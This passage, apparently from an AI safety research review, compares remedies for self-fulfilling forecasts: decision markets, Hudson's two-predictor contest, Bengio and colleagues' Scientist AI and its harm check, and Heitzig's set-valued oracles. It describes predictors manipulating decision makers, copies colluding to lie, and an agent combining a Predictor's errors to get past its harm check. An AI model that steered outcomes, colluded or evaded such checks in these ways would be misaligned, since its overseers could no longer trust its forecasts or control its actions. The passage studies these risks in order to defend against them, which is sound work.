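The same problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed as a way to make choices. In a decision market, people bet on the outcome of each possible action. The organiser takes the action that the market rates most likely to succeed and cancels the bets on the others. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to hire one of two developers. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she bets honestly, the manager hires B and her bets on A are cancelled, so she earns nothing for knowing more about A. She can instead raise A's odds to 70% and push B's below that, so that the manager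 hires A. Her bets against B are then cancelled, and she can expect a profit on A.

The expert wants the manager to choose the developer she knows more about than the market does, regardless of whose work is easier to predict.

### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to choose the action partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. If d is the probability of taking an action and s is the expected score of the forecast for it, that action contributes

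d × (s/d) = s

to the forecaster's expected total. The probability cancels out, so she can't gain by changing it. Her expected total is the same as if the decision maker had tried every action and scored every forecast.

Suppose the hospital randomly assigns 90% of patients to the treatment with the better forecast and 10% to the other. Random assignment alone does not remove the incentive to lie, because the lie about A still lowers the expected Brier loss from 0.24 to 0.20. But if the hospital divides each patient's loss by the probability of assigning the treatment that patient received, the expected loss is 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44 for the honest forecasts and 0.34 + 0.19 = 0.53 for the dishonest ones.

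Chen and colleagues prove that honesty about every action is a forecaster's only best strategy only if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. Rare actions then have very large effects on the score. If the hospital gave a treatment to one patient in a thousand, that patient's result would count a thousand times as much as it otherwise would. If the decision maker pays forecasters by this score, her possible losses grow without limit as an action's probability approaches zero. A developer who trained an AI system with this score would need a great deal of data to average out the rare cases.

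*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to apply the same idea to ordinary trading. If the organiser has a 10% chance of taking an action, a contract on that action's success pays $10 instead of $1, but only if the organiser takes the action and it succeeds. Traders don't need to know the probability in advance, as long as they trust that no action has a probability of zero.

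A hospital that is unsure which of two treatments is better may be happy to randomise, as in a clinical trial. But to randomise school closures, a government would have to leave schools open in some epidemics even though it expected this to overwhelm the hospitals. Hudson doubts that people can commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at random, and adds that they may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

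The hospital could instead pay the forecaster for each patient who recovers. She would then want the hospital to use treatment A, but she would earn the same for any forecasts that ranked A first, even inaccurate ones. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to outweigh the difference between the two treatments. This works if the hospital can express everything it wants as a number. Hudson objects that people often can't do this, and that some outcomes may change what they want or whether they can report it honestly.

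Boeken and colleagues' other remedy is to stop rewarding predictability. If a developer can observe several cases after the same forecast, it can leave out the part of the Brier loss that comes from uncertainty and estimate the squared error alone as

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1),

where p is the forecast, n is the number of cases and r is the share of them in which the event happened. The second term corrects for chance variation in r. For the bank with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, a forecast of 0% now has an expected penalty of 0.04, while the honest forecast of one third has none. The method needs at least two comparable cases for each action taken, so it could work for thousands of similar loans but not for a single election. In the hospital example, the forecaster would no longer gain by lying about A, but the lie would not cost her anything either.

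Accuracy scores do not help if the forecaster also has a stake in which action people take. Chen and colleagues leave such cases aside. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) credits Boutilier with a 2012 method for offsetting a stake of known size, but the forecaster may keep her stake secret. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues that Chen's remedy is unavailable when the stake is part of the forecaster's nature. An AI system might have such a stake if its training also rewarded it for selling one of the treatments.

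### Two predictors and one outcome

Hudson proposes to reward predictors only for their accuracy relative to each other. Two AI systems each forecast the result of every action. The decision maker looks at the more favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. Each predictor's score is its accuracy on that action minus the other's, so the two scores add to zero.

If the action makes the outcome easier to predict, both predictors become more accurate and the benefit cancels out. Each predictor can still improve its score by being more accurate than its rival.

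Hudson's proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. It concerns equilibria, which are pairs of reports where neither predictor can gain by changing its own. In equilibrium, each predictor's expected score must be zero, because either could guarantee itself zero by copying the other. The rest of the proof rules out two kinds of lie, which the hospital example can illustrate.

Suppose a predictor exaggerates B's success rate as 60%, so the hospital uses B. If its rival reports the true 25%, the hospital still uses B, because it goes by the more favourable forecast, and the rival wins by 0.35², or about 0.12. If both predictors instead report 20% for A to make the hospital choose B, either can switch to the true 50%, which makes the hospital use A, and win by 0.3², or 0.09. Neither lie can therefore be part of an equilibrium. In equilibrium, both predictors are honest about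 A, and the hospital uses it without having to randomise.

Forecasts for the other treatment, B, may still be wrong. Under the Brier loss, a predictor could report any success rate below 50% for B without letting its rival gain. The logarithmic score is stricter, because if a predictor reported less than about 8% for B, its rival could gain by exaggerating B's success rate just enough to make the hospital use it.

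A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose at random among the actions she finds acceptable. Unlike Chen's remedy, this never requires her to risk a disastrous action. Alternatively, she could take an action the predictors disagree about whenever there is one. In theory this makes them honest about every action, but in practice tiny errors would make them disagree about every action, and her choice would have little to do with what she wanted.

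Hudson also proves that a symmetric score must have this zero-sum form if it makes the predictors honest about the best action and leads the decision maker to take it. Developers are therefore unlikely to get these incentives by accident. The theorem does not cover scores that include the decision maker's goals, such as payment for each recovery.

The list of actions has to be detailed. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about the dishes. A predictor could still influence what she orders. If it forecasts that she won't enjoy her meal, she might choose something cheap. A detailed list can be very long, but the decision maker can repeatedly divide it in half and ask which half would lead to the better result. About ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 actions.

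The contest can also be adapted to a single published forecast, which would help with crowds. One predictor publishes a forecast, and the other reads it and then makes its own in secret. If the first predictor publishes 0% for the bank with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, the second can answer 20% and win by 0.04. The second can't beat a published forecast of one third, so the first does best by publishing the self-consistent forecast. With the three-depositor bank, the first predictor would have no reason to prefer 2.1% or 97.9%, which make the outcome more predictable, to 50%, but it would also have no reason to choose the forecast that saves the bank.

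### Hudson's simulation

Hudson tested the contest in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences was more likely to choose actions with more favorable forecasts. When calculating how to adjust the predictors, Hudson included the forecasts' effect on the outcome, which ordinary supervised training leaves out.

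Without the contest, the predictor became very accurate about the actions the decision maker chose, because it influenced her to choose predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and her results stopped improving. These problems were self-reinforcing, because the worse the predictor's forecast for an action was, the more it gained by steering her away from that action. With the contest, both its accuracy across all the actions and her results kept improving.

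In another experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker. Competing against an exact copy of itself reduced a predictor's manipulation about as much as training that ignored the forecast's influence. Manipulation fell faster and further when Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to make the two sets of forecasts differ slightly. Hudson suggests this may have led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. The main findings also held with the Brier loss, with more than two predictors and with predictors that had first trained on historical data.

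The simulation shows that the contest can counteract a strong incentive to manipulate. The result is weaker evidence about real forecasters, because Hudson built the incentive into the training and both predictors came from the same network.

### Collusion and unequal knowledge

Unlike the traders in the section on markets, who could both earn more by holding back, Hudson's predictors can't both gain by colluding, because their scores always add up to zero. But if both report 20% for treatment A, each scores zero, just as if both had been honest. Two systems that wanted the hospital to use B for some other reason could therefore lie together without lowering their scores, as long as neither took the chance to win by telling the truth.

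Collusion is more likely between copies of the same model. Each copy might reason that the other's report will match its own, so it can't expect to win by switching to the truth. Using systems from different companies would make collusion less likely, but they would probably have different information, and Hudson's proof assumes that they have the same information.

Suppose one predictor knows that the true success rates are 50% for A and 25% for B, while its rival believes and reports that they are 40% and 45%. If the first predictor is honest, the hospital uses A, and the predictor wins by 0.1², or 0.01. If it instead reports 30% for A, the more favourable forecasts are 40% for A and 45% for B, so the hospital uses B. The predictor then wins by 0.2², or 0.04, because its rival is more mistaken about B. Like the expert in the hiring example, it gains by steering the decision towards the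 option where its knowledge exceeds its rival's by more.

Developers therefore face a trade-off between copies of one model, which have nearly the same knowledge but may collude, and independent systems, which are less likely to collude but may exploit gaps in each other's knowledge. Slight differences between the forecasts from Hudson's single network did not lead to dishonesty, but the predictors had almost the same information. It is still unclear how much predictors' knowledge can differ before the method fails.

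The contest also assumes that predictors influence events only through their forecasts. A system that could send messages or spend money might win by making its own forecast come true and its rival's fail.

### Teaching the contest to a language model

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, when they learn to predict text that people have already written. Joint scoring makes no difference at this stage because a model's predictions can't change the text or the competing model's score. Subtracting that score therefore doesn't change the direction of training.

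Developers could add the contest later, using decisions that the model's forecasts influence. Human decisions would be slow and expensive to collect, so simple programs might have to make most of the decisions. The model might then learn to ignore its influence over those programs but not its influence over people. Hudson's simulation can't show how likely this is, because its predictors faced the same kind of decision maker throughout.

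## Training without feedback from consequences

Hudson's contest rewards predictors based on what happens after people read their forecasts, and relies on competition to cancel the advantage of steering the outcome. Bengio and colleagues would remove that reward. The central component of their proposed system, Scientist AI, is a Predictor that can forecast how people will react to its answers but never learns from what those answers caused.

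In *consequence-invariant* training, developers may not reward a forecast for its consequences. They also may not save several versions of the Predictor and keep whichever made the fewest errors after release.

### Recording who said what

Language models learn to predict text, some of it written by people who were lying, selling something or trying to keep their jobs. Bengio and colleagues think models may pick up these aims by imitation. A model might also repeat a rumour that a bank is insolvent simply because people often write such things.

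The training data for Scientist AI would separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, the results of computer programs and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that someone said something, with the source and date. If an analyst writes that a bank is insolvent, the dataset records that she wrote it, which is true whether or not the bank is insolvent. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded, applies the same idea to users' messages. The system would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words, so the message should have less effect than it does on a model trained to follow instructions.

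The Predictor treats the truth of the analyst's claim as an unknown that may help explain why she made it. Suppose 5% of similar banks are insolvent, and she calls 80% of insolvent banks and 10% of sound banks insolvent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this one is insolvent is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

If she called half of all sound banks insolvent, it would be only 8%. A user could ask whether the bank is insolvent or whether the analyst would say so, and get different answers.

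The full proposal extends this to every statement the system can express. It starts from a *prior*, P₀, which gives probabilities to possible causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. Combining the prior with a fixed dataset Dₙ gives the *posterior*,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

which is the probability of statement y given x and the data. Nobody can calculate this exactly for so many statements, so developers would train a neural network, Q, to approximate it. The training loss is zero only if Q matches Pₙ on every question. Another learned component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that bear on a question, such as whether the bank has hidden losses, and Q can average its answer over these possibilities.

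Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because its answers do not depend on what effects those answers would have, though poor data can still make it wrong.

### Forecasting the effect of a forecast

The Predictor has to treat publishing its forecast as an *intervention*, an action that sets a quantity from outside. Depositors who hear that a well-informed forecaster announced a 90% chance of failure may reasonably infer that the bank has bad loans. The Predictor instead considers what would happen if someone published 90% regardless of what the accounts show. Publishing the figure can change what depositors do next, but not the loans the bank has already made.

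In simplified notation, Q(y | x, do(p)) is the estimated probability of y if the system publishes p. This is the Predictor's estimate of the reaction function f(p), so a self-consistent forecast satisfies

p = Q(y | x, do(p)).

The Predictor therefore has a response model by design. Bengio and colleagues suggest including simple artificial cases in the training data where a forecast affects its own outcome. The Predictor could learn from these that forecasting a 90% chance of a bank run starts one, but training must not adjust its forecasts to bring about particular results.

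They also define consequence-invariance mathematically. If we relabel the possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat any predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike.

In one of their examples, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is self-consistent, so a predictor could steer the marker while remaining perfectly calibrated. Left and right are mirror images in this world, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 75% at −5 must forecast 25% at +5. The first forecast pushes the marker towards +10 but the second pushes it away, so the predictor can't steer it to +10 from every starting point. It could still keep the marker near zero, which is its own mirror image,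 so the protection depends on which symmetries the world has.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. A partly trained network usually isn't, because its errors can be skewed, so they require consequence-invariance only of the training process. They admit that this property is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and they have not fully worked out how its mathematical definition relates to the plain rule against learning from consequences.

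### Checking for harm before release

An outer program called the Scaffold controls which forecasts are published. Its designers specify a harmful event, H, and the program uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of H if it releases a forecast and if it releases nothing. It withholds the forecast if, by these estimates, releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a chosen threshold.

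In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so the program gives no answer.

The check can also apply to the bank with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. Suppose the harmful event is the bank's failure, and a fifth of such banks fail when nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing the self-consistent forecast of one third doubles the odds of failure, from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises the log-odds by about 0.69. A threshold of 0.5 would block this forecast, but a threshold of 1 would allow it.

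However, silence may also cause harm. If the system usually answers questions about banks, depositors may take a missing answer as a bad sign and withdraw their money. The Predictor could forecast this reaction, but the program might still have no safe option.

When no forecast is self-consistent, as in the epidemic example, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the program could publish the forecast with the smallest gap between p and f(p). Here this is 50%, which leads the government to do nothing. The risk is then 90%, so the forecast is wrong by 40 points. The harm check would not block it, because the risk would also have been 90% without a forecast. A forecast of 51% would be wrong by 41 points but would lead the government to close schools, which would reduce the risk to 10%. Bengio and colleagues say their check assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Designers could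 add a rule that favours the safer forecast, provided they state it openly and auditors can examine it.

### The safety bound

The Predictor supplies the estimates for its own harm check, so the check could fail if it consistently underestimated harm. The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces such a predictor. It calls a predictor *dangerous* if releasing its answers, after the check, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering anything. The posterior Pₙ supplies the probabilities for this comparison. At every step of training,

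P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues define these two factors by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so predictors in the same band match the posterior about equally well. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C_bad is an upper limit on how much training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band and training can multiply this share by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

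The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't exceed that limit either. Showing that the two factors are small is harder, and in practice nobody can calculate either of them directly.

The argument that R_shell is small relies on serious harm requiring many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could severely damage the mental health of 100 users only if the check wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any particular one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

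0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues offer this calculation only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But the assumption greatly affects the result, because a single flaw can cause thousands of errors. A predictor that underestimated how much flattery harms lonely people might approve all 10,000 messages for that reason. If the errors always occurred together, the share would be 1%.

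The argument about C_bad depends on consequence-invariance. If training never rewards consequences, it doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors over others with the same loss. It could still favour them by accident, for instance if they had larger gradients. This effect seems unlikely to be large, but the bound requires a numerical limit on it. If R_shell is one in a billion and training can multiply the dangerous share a billion times, the bound is an uninformative 100%.

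Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that it is small, especially for the bands that matter most, because a random network almost never matches the posterior as well as a trained one does. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling these rare networks with methods from statistical physics.

The bound also offers little protection against a bank run, because it is meant for harms that require many errors or very large ones, but one moderately wrong forecast from a trusted system could start a run.

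### What the argument assumes

| Claim | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the model |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, assuming that training can't enrich any band by more than C_bad |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Argued informally, with a more detailed mathematical version that needs further assumptions |
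| The trained network comes close to the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| The network understands factual questions as intended, even where its data contain mostly claims | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| The exact posterior's answers would be safe after the harm check | Assumed |

The last assumption is stronger than it looks, because small risks can add up. If each answer raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1 and these increases added together, 100 answers would raise the risk from 1% to above 99%. Designers would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each answer.

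Bengio and colleagues also offer a weaker result that does not assume that C_bad is small. If the network approaches the posterior as training continues, and the posterior is safe after the check, the system becomes safe in the limit. This guarantees nothing about a network after a finite amount of training.

Many dangers also fall outside the guarantee. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or people who misuse accurate answers. Nor does it cover hazards that cannot be recognised from the information in the dataset, or someone rigging the data or the prior. Questions designed to trick the system, agents built on the Predictor and interactions between several Predictors are left for later work.

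The design only partly solves the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to reveal what it internally represents as true. The Explainer has to express its suggestions in ordinary language, and Q then checks how well they fit together. But the network could still contain information about a danger without including it in these explanations.

### Choosing among self-consistent forecasts

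A system trained without any reward for steering still needs a way to choose which forecast to publish when several would come true. The three-depositor bank had self-consistent forecasts of 2.1%, 50% and 97.9%. Bengio and colleagues let the outer program choose by explicit rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. Under that rule, the program would publish 2.1%, and the bank would probably survive. The program would be choosing the forecast for its effect, but any of the three would be correct if published, and auditors could inspect the rule behind the choice.

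A rule for publishing the least harmful self-consistent forecast is harder to write for elections. If voters like to back a winner, forecasts of 30% and 70% for the same candidate might both be self-consistent. To choose the less harmful one, a program would have to judge whether she should win.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig proposes publishing a set of probabilities to avoid choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if published because she and her investors would react to them. Any single answer would favour one of these futures without a basis in her question.

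Let f(C) be the true probability after the system publishes the set C. Heitzig requires that

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

This means that if a reader acts on any part of C, the resulting probability will still be in C. Every probability in C must also be one that would result from acting on some part of C. The empty set counts as a part and stands for giving no answer, so C always includes the baseline, the probability of the event when the system publishes nothing.

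More than one set may satisfy this equation, so the system publishes the smallest. Adding to a set never removes reactions it already allowed, so a theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees a solution contained in all the others. Requiring only that f(C) be somewhere in C would not be enough. In the startup example, {10%} and {90%} would both meet that requirement but have nothing in common, so the system would again have to choose between them.

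If the answer has to be an interval, it is easy to calculate under three conditions. The true probability must vary continuously with a single published forecast, a higher forecast must never lower that probability, and publishing a range must never cause a reaction outside the range of reactions to the single figures in it. The smallest interval then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly revising.

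For the bank with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, suppose again that the baseline is 20%. This assumption is separate from f(0) = 20%, which describes what happens after a published forecast of 0%. Repeated revision gives 28%, 31.2%, 32.5%, approaching 33⅓%, so the system would publish "20% to 33⅓%". If depositors act on any figure or range within this interval, the true probability will be between 28% and 33⅓%. If they act as though there had been no answer, it will be 20%. The interval includes the figures between 20% and 28% only because the answer has to be an interval.

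This bank has only one self-consistent forecast, so there is no choice to make between forecasts, and the interval is less precise than a single number. The three-depositor bank is a better test. If it meets the condition on ranges, the published interval depends on the baseline as follows.

| Chance of failure with no forecast | Published interval |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% to 2.1% |
| 49% | 2.1% to 49% |
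| 51% | 51% to 97.9% |

The rule leaves no room for a preference about the bank's fate, but near 50%, a two-point error in the estimated baseline completely changes the answer. The system would rarely observe the baseline if it answered every question. Heitzig lists estimating reactions to unpublished reports as a related open problem. His proposal therefore moves some of the influence over the outcome from the choice of forecast to the estimates behind it. This is still an improvement, because researchers can test an estimate of the baseline by withholding some forecasts, but they can't use accuracy to choose between two correct forecasts.

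Heitzig also describes a more even-handed version that always includes every self-consistent forecast. For the same bank, with a baseline of 2%, it would give an interval from 2% to 97.9%, which gives depositors almost no information and might frighten them. In the startup example, where the baseline is 40%, the smallest set includes 10% but leaves out 80% and 90%, because revising the forecast from 40% lowers it. The even-handed version gives an interval from 10% to 90%.

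Heitzig would score the network's estimates against what happened after publication, whereas Bengio and colleagues would allow those outcomes only as data for a later training run. Heitzig argues that his method is safe if no training signal passes through the search that selects the published set, because gradient descent then could not train the network to influence the selection. But if developers compared whole networks by their scores after release, they could still favour one whose mistaken estimates led to more predictable events. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if they do not end in a self-consistent forecast. A rule for choosing among self-consistent forecasts does not remove that danger by itself.

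### When old forecasts enter the data

Each training run uses a fixed dataset, but the next run's dataset can include events that the previous Predictor's forecasts caused. Bengio and colleagues allow this if the events enter as ordinary records. For example, the records could show that the previous Predictor announced a 90% chance that a bank would fail, and that depositors then rushed to withdraw their money. A new Predictor could learn that the announcement contributed to the failure, instead of concluding that banks with good loans often fail. This works only if the dataset includes the forecast. If many depositors had received it by asking a chatbot privately, the dataset might omit it, and the bank run might seem to have started for no reason.

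Developers could also reintroduce feedback from consequences between training runs. The proposal forbids selecting future Predictors based on how earlier ones performed in the world, but a company will know which version its customers preferred and may keep that version's settings.

The effect depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose a company trains 20 versions, and each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous in the theorem's sense. Even if the company picks the best-selling version, its chance of picking a dangerous one is at most 20 in a million. Mild steering need not be rare. Ordinary differences between training runs could produce a version that slightly understates the risk for the bank with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p and so scores better after release. If each new version built on the last winner, these small errors could accumulate.

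### Agents that use an honest predictor

People can use an honest, unmodified Predictor to manipulate others. Suppose a political campaign writes 1,000 messages and asks the Predictor how likely a certain voter is to stay home on election day after reading each one. The Predictor answers accurately every time, and the campaign sends the message with the highest probability. The campaign has combined its own goal with the Predictor's model of how the voter responds, so the two together have planning theory of mind.

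The harm check would prevent this only if its designers had counted such manipulation as harmful and the campaign could not remove the check. A company can run the check on its own servers, but anyone with a copy of the network could leave it out. LawZero says its training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but does not claim that it produces a morally good system. The Predictor can forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle without being committed to that principle.

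Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a more protective use, in which the Predictor supervises an AI agent. If the agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, to interrupt an essential service and to create a new weakness. The surrounding software then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

The reasoning behind the safety bound relies on it being rare for a predictor's errors to happen to fit together into a harmful plan. An agent that searches for a way past the check could undermine this reasoning by finding scattered errors and combining them itself. If the Predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 such plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. A limit on repeated attempts would help. Lu and Bengio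 also recommend independent checks, and monitoring that the agent cannot alter.

### Cost and competition

Much of Scientist AI is still a set of requirements. Bengio and colleagues do not provide a finished method for sorting text into facts and claims, and they list tests of their main assumptions as future work. One test would be to query the network about the same claim as a fact and as something a person said, and see whether it distinguishes the two. Others would check whether rephrasing or translating a question changes the network's answers. Krueger and colleagues' unit tests, described in an earlier section, would also be a good starting point.

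The design could be expensive. The safety argument requires training the Predictor only on sorted data, so developers could not start from an existing language model. They would have to sort an enormous amount of text and train a large network from scratch. Bengio and colleagues argue that the sorted data would keep all the information that language models learn from, and that the outer program could still search the web, use tools and carry out tasks. They have not shown that the system would perform as well as its competitors in practice.

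Competitors can train on the outcomes of published forecasts, and may score better on the usual measure of accuracy as a result. For the bank with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, the false forecast of 0% has a 10% lower expected Brier loss than the honest one, so a customer who compared track records might buy the forecasts that had been steering events. Customers could avoid this by comparing forecasters on questions that no forecast can affect, or on sealed forecasts that nobody reads until the outcome is known.
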